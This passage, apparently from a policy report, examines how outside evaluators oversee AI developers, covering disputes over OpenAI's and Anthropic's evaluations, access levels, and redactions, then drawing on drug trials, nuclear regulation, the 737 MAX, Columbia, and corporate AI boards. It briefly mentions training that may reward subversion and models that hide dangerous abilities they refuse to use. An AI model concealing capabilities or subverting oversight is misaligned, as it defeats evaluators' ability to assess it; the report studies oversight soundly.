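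Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Messages between colleagues might show evaluators a problem they would never have thought to ask about. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

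OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurance said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review. This is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods, which the evaluators' open letter didn't ask for.

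The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had fired three safety employees, who later said they worried the company was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the pilots were announced, he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knew how OpenAI worked with evaluators, but he also had reason to resent the company. The firings alone don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for supporting outside review.

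In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

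If Meinke is right, Apollo can't do most of what it planned. Reviewers who see only one part of one training run could tell whether that part rewarded subversion, but they would learn little about Apollo's other questions, which concern tests, internal use and detection.

Apollo Research could complain publicly because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the pilot. They don't give an evaluator more access, but they make it harder for a company to advertise a narrow review as a broad one.

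### Standards for access

OpenAI is right that there is no agreement on what embedded evaluators should see, but there are standards for outside evaluations in general. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. An evaluator uses its checklist to tell readers which conditions a review met. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot.

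AEF-1 requires evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics they are evaluating. This is sensible, because someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice doesn't need to see its training data. But an evaluation can therefore meet the standard with little access if its question is narrow enough. Apollo would need far less access to report on one part of a training run than on whether OpenAI's models are trustworthy.

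The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. To clarify this, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send it prompts and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
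| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal data, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | Substantial | A new model that is significantly more capable |
| AL3 | White-box: examine all its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | A dramatic increase in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

An evaluator with enough access to retrain a model may uncover a dangerous ability that the model normally refuses to use, and one with more time and information can recognise a false alarm. Charnock and colleagues also consider time separately from the type of access, because a team with white-box access for three days may learn less than one with black-box access for a month.

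These access levels differ from the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed, which describe how confident an auditor can be about a whole company. The access levels suit tests of a single model much better than embedded work. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR learned a great deal about unreleased models even though it could not prompt them. A scale for embedded evaluators would have to cover access to internal messages, conversations with staff and records of how the company uses its models. It would also have to cover publication, since an evaluator might have AL3 access and still be unable to tell anyone what it found.

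### The reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some things from evaluators. Someone who can retrain a model and inspect its safety filters learns how to defeat them, and could misuse that knowledge or have it stolen. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Supervising evaluators also takes time from staff who may already be overworked.

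Evaluators are attractive targets for hackers because they hold the secrets of several companies. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was taken in either incident, but future attackers might obtain some.

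Most of these risks have familiar remedies. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries let inspectors read documents in secure rooms, give them temporary accounts and log every file they open. Embedded evaluators already work under similar conditions, often on the company's own equipment. That weakens the security case for keeping OpenAI's evaluators out of Slack, since they could read it on a computer that OpenAI controls. Protecting privacy and legal advice is a better reason to withhold some messages, but it doesn't justify withholding all of them.

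The case for secrecy is stronger for publication, because nobody can take back a published training method. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, argued that the details Anthropic redacted were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument also matters to people who want AI development to slow down, since publishing the evidence might cause the acceleration METR was measuring.

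The same redactions also protect Anthropic's business. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, in what could have been the largest such sale ever. A safety-minded company and a purely commercial one would both want to hide a method that makes AI research faster, so outsiders can't infer Anthropic's motive from the redactions. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

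Evaluators need some secrecy as well. If a developer sees the questions in a test, it may train its next model on them, even by accident, and the model could then pass without being any safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluations should protect both sides' privacy and explores using cryptography and secure hardware to do so. Secrecy is especially hard for embedded evaluators, because the company can probably see whatever they run on its machines.

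### What a redacted verdict tells a reader

How suspicious readers should be of a redaction depends on what the company is allowed to redact. Suppose that in 20 of 100 reviews the evidence would alarm an informed reader, and that half of all reviews involve real trade secrets. These figures are invented, and they assume that the verdict alone wouldn't reveal the alarming evidence.

| What the company may do | Reviews with redactions | Chance of alarming evidence behind a redaction | Chance of hidden alarming evidence if readers see no sign of redaction |
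|---|---|---|---|
| Redact only trade secrets, and the evaluator says so | 50 | 20% | 0% |
| Redact trade secrets and bad news, and the evaluator says so | 60 | 33% | 0% |
| Redact trade secrets and bad news without telling anyone | 60 | Readers can't tell which reviews these are | 20% |

In the first case, readers can't infer from a redaction whether the news is bad. In the second, a redaction should make them more suspicious. In the third, the company's silence makes readers suspect every review equally, including the 40 with nothing to hide. A right to disclose redactions therefore helps honest companies as well as readers. It works less well if evaluators mention only the redactions they consider important, as METR did in May, because readers then have to trust the evaluator's judgment.

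METR could publish the main conclusions of its November assessment even where they were awkward for Anthropic. Readers therefore know what METR thinks, but they have much less information for judging whether it is right.

METR concluded that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, partly because of evidence that the public can't see. Its main analysis of the benchmark results it could publish found that Anthropic's scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how hard the test tasks were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. From these results alone, a reader could conclude that Anthropic had hardly sped up or that it had almost tripled its pace.

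METR also said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. So besides trusting METR to report honestly, readers have to trust its judgement, and METR acknowledged that they had to do so "much more than would be ideal."

Readers have some reasons to trust METR's conclusions. METR's review was not subject to a veto, and METR disclosed what was missing and disagreed with Anthropic where it saw fit. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he and METR may share assumptions as well as evidence. It is also unclear which answer would have suited Anthropic best, since a high figure might impress investors but alarm regulators.

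I think the finding is good evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but much weaker evidence that the true factor was close to two. Many people seem to have concluded more than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

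A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgement without revealing secrets. It would need to reach its own conclusions before reading METR's, and preferably have different funders and training. Two evaluators who agreed would be more convincing than one, and if they disagreed, readers would learn how much the conclusions depend on interpretation. A government office or a public overseer could also read the unredacted report and say whether each redaction was justified.

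Redactions could also expire. Details that would help a competitor today may be of no use to one in two years, but researchers could still use them to check whether METR had read the evidence correctly. In their open letter, the evaluators ask for time limits on redactions, and one of OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025 already ended confidentiality after two years. But that contract made an exception for anything still a trade secret, which might cover the evidence people most want to see.

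## Can a reviewer stop anything? Evidence from trials, nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft

METR could publish its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but nothing in the published terms lets METR hold a model back. Most AI evaluators are in the same position. They can persuade or embarrass a company, but the company decides whether to release the model. Bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and some AI companies have given their own boards power over releases. Older industries have a much longer record of what happens after a reviewer objects.

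### Committees that can end a drug trial

In most large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, because knowing could change how patients report symptoms or how doctors treat them. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, therefore checks whether the drug is killing people. The committee is often the only group that sees results broken down by treatment while the trial is running, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024).

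A data monitoring committee has little formal power. It can only recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, and US rules require a committee only for some emergency research, as Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains. Before the FDA issued guidance in 2006, sponsors often tried to put their own employees on these committees or have them attend meetings and see the results, according to Cytel's *The FDA's New Draft Guidance on DMCs*.

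What strengthens the committee's hand is a stopping boundary, which the trial's designers set before any results come in. At each review, a statistician divides the difference between the two groups by the difference that chance alone would typically produce. If the drug does nothing, the resulting score will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. But a committee that looks five times and stops at the first score outside that range will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. So the designers demand stronger evidence at the early reviews. One common scheme for five equally spaced reviews sets the boundary at 2.04 × √(5/k), where k is the number of the review:

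| Review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to stop | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The committee may still use its judgement, but it has to explain why it is ignoring a limit that everyone accepted before they knew whom it would disadvantage.

The Women's Health Initiative, a US government programme, ran one of the best-known trials to end this way. Its researchers gave 8,506 women oestrogen plus progestin and 8,102 a placebo, and planned to follow them until 2005. Many doctors expected the hormones to protect the heart. In 2000 and 2001 the committee saw small increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots. The increases had not crossed a boundary for stopping the trial, so it continued, but the committee had the researchers tell the participants about them.

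On 31 May 2002 the score for breast cancer reached 3.19 in the direction of harm, well past its boundary of 2.32. There had been 166 cases among the women taking hormones and 124 among the others. Comparing those totals alone gives a score of only about 2, but the designers expected any effect to take years, so they had chosen a test that gave more weight to later cancers. They had also asked for an index of the main benefits and harms, which pointed towards harm too. The committee recommended stopping, and the government ended that part of the trial in July, three years early.

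For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, there were about eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer and eight extra strokes, but also six fewer colorectal cancers and five fewer hip fractures. No doctor could have noticed effects that small in her own patients. The women were 63 on average, and researchers have argued ever since about how far the result applies to women in their early fifties. The stopping boundary was used to decide only whether to keep giving these women the pills, not whether anyone should take them.

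The government ran this trial, so no company had to agree to end it. A company that sponsors a trial can in principle ignore its committee. But the FDA can halt the trial, ethics boards can withdraw their approval, and if the sponsor continues after a written warning, any patient who later sues can use that warning as evidence.

The committee also has to be prepared to assess the kind of harm that occurs. In late 1999, the committee for a Merck trial of the painkiller Vioxx learned that 79 patients taking it had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking an older drug. Merck had designed the trial mainly to study stomach problems. The committee, whose chair owned Merck shares, let the trial continue and didn't ask the company for a plan to analyse heart problems until December. Five years later, in a different trial, another committee saw 46 serious cardiovascular events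 on Vioxx and 26 on placebo and recommended stopping the trial. Merck withdrew the drug from sale within days.

The two trials differed in other ways. The first compared Vioxx with an older drug, which some people could argue was protecting hearts. But the first trial's committee had to decide how much harm was too much after harm had already happened, when it is easiest to ask for a little more data.

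### How the nuclear industry polices itself

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners of every American nuclear plant feared that another accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to regulate themselves. Rees, whose book *Hostages of Each Other* is named for this shared risk, credits their self-regulation with a surprising success in transforming nuclear safety.

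Every couple of years INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team spends about two weeks watching people work, then reports privately to the chief executive and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but its rating has force for three reasons.

- Insurance. The owners' mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
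- Other chief executives. INPO discusses the ratings at a closed annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose business he is endangering.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This federal agency can shut a plant, so an owner who ignores INPO risks having to deal with the government instead.

The regulator's part seems to have been essential. INPO had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix it. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. While the plant was closed and losing money, INPO's president attacked the company's recovery plan in a letter to its leaders. Within months of the letter, the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired.

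The number of emergency shutdowns per reactor fell steeply in the two decades after INPO's founding. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC was also becoming stricter and owners were learning that a reliable plant makes more money.

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, is the main evidence on the other side. In 2001 the NRC asked owners of plants like it to check for cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. NRC staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by 31 December. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected that the plant could run safely until a planned shutdown at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and accepted a shutdown on 16 February, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group.

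In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the lid. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the hole was about 4 by 5 inches across and 6 inches deep, and went through the carbon steel to the stainless steel lining. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, wrote that only about a quarter of an inch of metal was left, and that a break could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

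The NRC had the power to order an early shutdown. Its inspector general later concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of one had strongly influenced the agency's decision. He also thought the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the standard in its rules was reasonable assurance of safety.

But the delay lasted only about seven weeks, while signs of the corrosion dated back to at least 1998. For most of that time, neither the NRC nor INPO raised an objection for FirstEnergy to resist. INPO's inspectors must have visited more than once while acid was corroding the lid. A respondent in NRC's *External Stakeholder Survey Results* recalled a regional head of the agency saying that Davis-Besse had received little attention because the agency thought it performed well. A task force found that the NRC, the owner and the industry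 had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

The system worked better afterwards. The NRC kept the plant closed for two years. INPO made safety culture the theme of its 2002 chief executives' meeting, and in November it sent the industry an analysis that listed problems with independent oversight and an excessive focus on production among the causes. But the analysis was confidential, and the public learned that INPO feared other plants had the same priorities only because someone leaked it to the *New York Times* (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely in private, but outsiders can't easily check what rating it had given Davis-Besse.

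Some critics think INPO is too strict. The blogger Devanney complains that it is a monopoly controlled by the big utilities and that it ignores cost. If he is right, a body can belong to an industry and still be demanding, as long as its members suffer from one another's accidents. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US commission wanted oil companies to create a similar body to supplement government regulation, according to Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*.

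AI companies considering an industry standards body might find INPO hard to copy. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so a utility lost nothing by teaching a distant one to run its reactor better. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a scandal at one can send business to another. They would be more like the nuclear industry if each believed that one disaster would bring all of them under much tighter control, but they would also need a government regulator like the NRC.

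### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

No airliner can enter service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The FAA has more power than any AI evaluator, and it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people on board.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time. In each crash that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so many pilots didn't know it existed.

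The FAA has too few staff to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. It intended these "authorized representatives", whom Boeing paid, to handle routine matters. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a survey Boeing ran that month, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

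The House investigators documented four cases in which representatives knew something important and apparently didn't tell the FAA.

- In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and more pilot training.
- Four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
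- In 2016 one of them asked inside Boeing what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received bad sensor data. Boeing didn't properly address the concern.
- One of them knew in 2017 and 2018 that Boeing was delivering planes in which a warning about disagreeing sensors didn't work.

These reviewers knew about the problems, and at least one tried to report concerns, but they went to the company. The investigators noted that some of this broke no rules, and that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. Democratic staff wrote the report without their Republican colleagues, so its claim of "regulatory capture" deserves some caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and records.

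Better representatives would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers and sided with Boeing, as they did in disputes about rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report safety problems.

The FAA had a second chance to stop the MAX after the first crash, when its analysts estimated that without a fix, the plane might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. They had relied heavily on American certification when they first approved the plane, but they could ground it without permission from Boeing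 or the FAA.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer appoints to act on the agency's behalf, and these representatives may speak to the agency directly. Supervisors at the manufacturer face fines if they interfere with the representatives' work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's new structure gave the representatives more independence, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff decisions.

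In January 2024 a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had failed to refit four bolts. This was a manufacturing error, so it isn't much of a test of reforms to design approval. The FAA responded more firmly than in 2018, though. It grounded similar planes the next day and then stopped Boeing from raising production of the MAX above 38 a month, a limit it kept until October 2025.

### Safety staff on the shuttle programme's budget

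During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw it on film the next day and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA had plenty of safety staff. They sat on both the team that studied the foam strike and the team that managed the mission, but were "largely silent" throughout, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The board attributed much of this to funding. NASA's programmes "bought" safety services from the agency's centres, so the shuttle programme paid the people who were supposed to check it and decided how much safety work to buy. One official held four overlapping posts and had to provide independent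 assessments of his own work.

The safety staff also lacked the means to do their own analysis, so in meetings they could either accept the programme's figures or argue against people who almost always knew more. The engineers who wanted pictures of the shuttle had a similar problem, because managers expected them to prove it was in danger before allowing them to look. The board thought a safe organisation would have demanded proof that Columbia was unharmed. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's inspector general described the same mistake of requiring proof of danger.

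NASA did have standards for the shuttle, but a standard does little good if the people it is meant to restrain can waive it. The original specifications didn't allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the spacecraft, yet foam came off on flight after flight. The shuttles came home, and managers started to treat the damage as a maintenance job. NASA also kept a list of 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the past 10 years.

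NASA had been warned about these problems before. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters but left safety staff elsewhere dependent on the programmes for money, as government auditors pointed out in 1990. In 1999 another review found that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force suggested requiring three "keys" to launch a shuttle, one of them held by an independent safety body. These reviewers were right, but for 17 years NASA could accept their reports without changing how safety staff were funded.

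The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs. It alone would grant waivers, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Having seen what happened to earlier advice, the board required a detailed plan for the authority before shuttles could fly again, and asked NASA to report to Congress on it every year.

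The model came partly from the US Navy, where the people who set technical requirements for submarines don't answer to those responsible for cost and schedule. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a certification programme called SUBSAFE and has since lost one, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force. Launches it had verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The Navy's record is impressive even though submarines also improved in other ways. The rocket figures are weaker evidence, because they came from a company briefing and the two groups of launches may have differed in many other ways.

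NASA did create separate lines of technical authority, which were tested in 2006 when its chief engineer and head of safety both declined to endorse launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off its tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

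So even the reformed reviewers could not stop a launch if the head of the agency was determined to go ahead. But the 2006 objection was written and public, and Griffin had to take personal responsibility for rejecting it, whereas in 2003 the engineers' worries never reached senior managers in a form that required an answer. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, just as the earlier foam strikes hadn't proved that foam was harmless.

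### What separates the cases

| | Standard set in advance | What could follow an objection | Whom the reviewers depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial committees | Usually a numerical boundary | A recommendation that is costly to ignore | The sponsor often pays, but they have careers elsewhere |
| INPO | Detailed, but calls for judgement | Higher premiums, peer pressure, attention from the NRC | The whole industry |
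| Boeing's representatives | Federal rules, with gaps in what Boeing had to disclose | Boeing could settle the matter internally | Boeing |
| Shuttle safety staff before 2003 | Yes, but the programme could waive it | The programme could carry on | The shuttle programme |

A preset standard helps because people agree to it before they know what it will require them to give up. But the standard alone did little at NASA, where the programme could waive it, or at Boeing, where an alarming simulator result stayed inside the company. In a drug trial, the committee sees the evidence before the sponsor does. An AI developer sees its own test results first and then decides what to show an evaluator. It could instead agree on a threshold with an outside group and have that group receive the results at the same time as the company's managers. The threshold would have to be clearer than Anthropic's early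 warning threshold evidently was, so that two honest people would agree on whether a model had crossed it.

Reviewers also need a sanction they can impose without the consent of the organisation they review. Foreign regulators could ground the MAX, and the NRC could close Peach Bottom. INPO gets some of its influence from the NRC and the insurer. But the NRC had the same power over Davis-Besse, and the FAA had it over the MAX, and both hesitated to use it because doing so would be expensive for the company. The power to stop things is therefore necessary in some cases but never enough on its own. Preset standards may help here too, since a regulator that has already said what would trigger a shutdown doesn't have to find the resolve to order one during a dispute about money.

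The separate reporting line matters most for whether anyone hears an objection. Some of Boeing's representatives and NASA's safety staff knew enough to worry, but their pay or budgets came from the people they would have had to confront. Embedded AI evaluators are better placed because they have a separate employer and can complain in public, but they still have no regulator equivalent to the FAA to complain to.

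### How much four cases can support

Four cases can't prove that these three features make review work. Each feature can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and four cases can cover at most half. The arrangements also differ in almost every other way. A drug trial has thousands of similar patients and deaths that are easy to count, whereas NASA had flown the shuttle only 113 times when it lost Columbia, and an AI developer may have to judge a kind of failure that has never happened.

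The selection of cases is a bigger problem, because Davis-Besse, the MAX and Columbia are famous for failures of review. Investigators rarely write long reports about design flaws that an authorized representative caught in time, and there may have been many of those. U.S. airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating most of its certification work. The Women's Health Initiative is just as unrepresentative in the other direction, because people remember a committee that stopped a trial more than those that waited too long.

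Comparisons within each field are more informative, because fewer other things differ between the two sides. The same drug went before two committees, and the Navy can compare its submarines before and after SUBSAFE. These comparisons mostly support the same conclusion as the four cases, though each has other possible explanations. Davis-Besse is a reason not to rely too heavily on the list of features. The plant had written rules, a regulator with the power to close it and inspectors who didn't work for its owner, yet for about four years nobody inspected the reactor lid properly.

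## Can a company bind itself? The record of corporate AI boards

A technology company can give outsiders some power over its decisions even if no law requires it, by signing a contract, funding a trust or changing its own charter. Several companies have set up boards since 2016, often when they were about to do something that worried people. Such an arrangement is hard to keep when the board objects to something the company badly wants to do, because a company can often close a board it created.

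### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, launched a health division in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted staff at London's Royal Free hospital to patients with signs of kidney injury. DeepMind knew people would worry about Google getting medical records, so it announced a panel of nine outside reviewers when it launched the division. The worry was reasonable, since the hospital had shared the records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind.

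DeepMind itself chose the members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. In the panel's first annual report (2017), co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote that he hadn't known any of them beforehand and had wanted people "who could be angry and critical". The members included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, who chaired the panel.

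The reviewers could see almost anything except confidential patient data, and they did not sign non-disclosure agreements. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and for experts they chose. They had no power to stop or change anything, but they could tell the public whatever they liked. Their only duty was to publish a report every year.

The panel made good use of this freedom. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that it hired a security firm to inspect everything from the app's code to the physical security of the data centre, then published the findings in full, including a few minor flaws. When he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider doing the same, it replied that it didn't need to because it knew its software was secure. The panel also commissioned a legal opinion, which found that DeepMind had not broken the law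 by handling the hospital's data. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the hospital had broken the law in its handling of the data. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reports that one privacy specialist generally approved of the panel's work but said the panel should have a data protection expert.

In 2017 the reviewers criticised DeepMind for an unclear data agreement with the hospital and for doing too little to engage the public, especially about its links to Google. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found that public engagement had since improved more than any other area. It still wanted a more diverse group of patient advisers, and objected that paying them in Marks & Spencer vouchers disadvantaged the poorest.

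The more serious criticisms in 2018 concerned the future. DeepMind Health hadn't explained how it would make money, and the reviewers worried that hospitals might become locked into its systems. The company had promised on its website that data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, yet its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers thought the cloud was secure but wanted DeepMind to explain what the promise meant. They also asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to break its promises, and recommended looking for ways to make public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owner.

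Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. The research returned to DeepMind's main laboratory, and the panel ended. According to Huppert, neither group that took over the work has used an equivalent panel.

The reviewers had seen the danger but could not easily follow it up. Huppert explains that because they had signed no confidentiality agreements, nobody could tell them what was happening at Alphabet. Their freedom to speak made their reports credible, but it also kept them away from the people who would decide the panel's future. Embedded AI evaluators have mostly accepted secrecy in return for access instead.

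The panel had also begun to give up a little independence. In 2018 it agreed that DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new reviewers, and that DeepMind would normally get five working days' notice of anything the panel published outside its annual report. Members would receive £6,157 a year, a reasonable payment given how much unpaid work they had done.

Huppert calls the results a "mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved how DeepMind Health worked but failed to show that the company was trustworthy. Journalists were used to sanitised reports and treated the panel's mild criticisms as signs of something worse, so DeepMind got little credit for choosing strict reviewers.

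### Google's council

On 26 March 2019, four months after DeepMind's announcement, Google introduced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Time reported that Google asked eight people to advise it on difficult questions about products such as facial recognition software. Google picked all of them. The council was to meet four times that year and make recommendations, which Google would be free to ignore. The council never met, so it is unclear how much its members would have seen.

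The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti declined his invitation to join Google's council within days. Thousands of Google employees backed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council over her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reported that the choice of a drone company executive revived concerns about military work. On 4 April Google added a note to its original announcement, Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying that it was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board".

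The episode shows how fragile a board is when the company appoints all its members, though not whether Google would have taken the council's advice. Each complaint about a member was a complaint about Google, and only Google had the authority to defend or replace that person. People who want review bodies to represent the public would also have to decide whose views to include, and Google's employees and the Heritage Foundation's supporters would have given very different answers.

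### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. In 2018 it recruited academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials to an ethics board. The first report of the Axon AI Ethics Board says the board's purpose was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products." Members could publish reports, and they saw products that Axon was still considering. Axon had also committed to consulting them.

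For several years this worked fairly well. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable to put on body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it off, according to Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that Axon later accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations on a car-mounted licence-plate reader. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. These are real achievements for people with no formal power, but Axon probably lost little by giving up a technology that didn't yet work well.

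The Taser drone was different because Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had wanted one for years. In a 2019 book he imagined a drone stopping a gunman at a daycare centre. The board spent more than a year considering a much narrower idea, a pilot study in which police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. It knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need.

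On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, along with cameras that would monitor constantly for an attack. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, says he "begged" Smith not to announce the plan before consulting the board.

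Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022, including Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. They wrote in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they understood their role was only advisory, but that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon halted its Taser drone plan as they left, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

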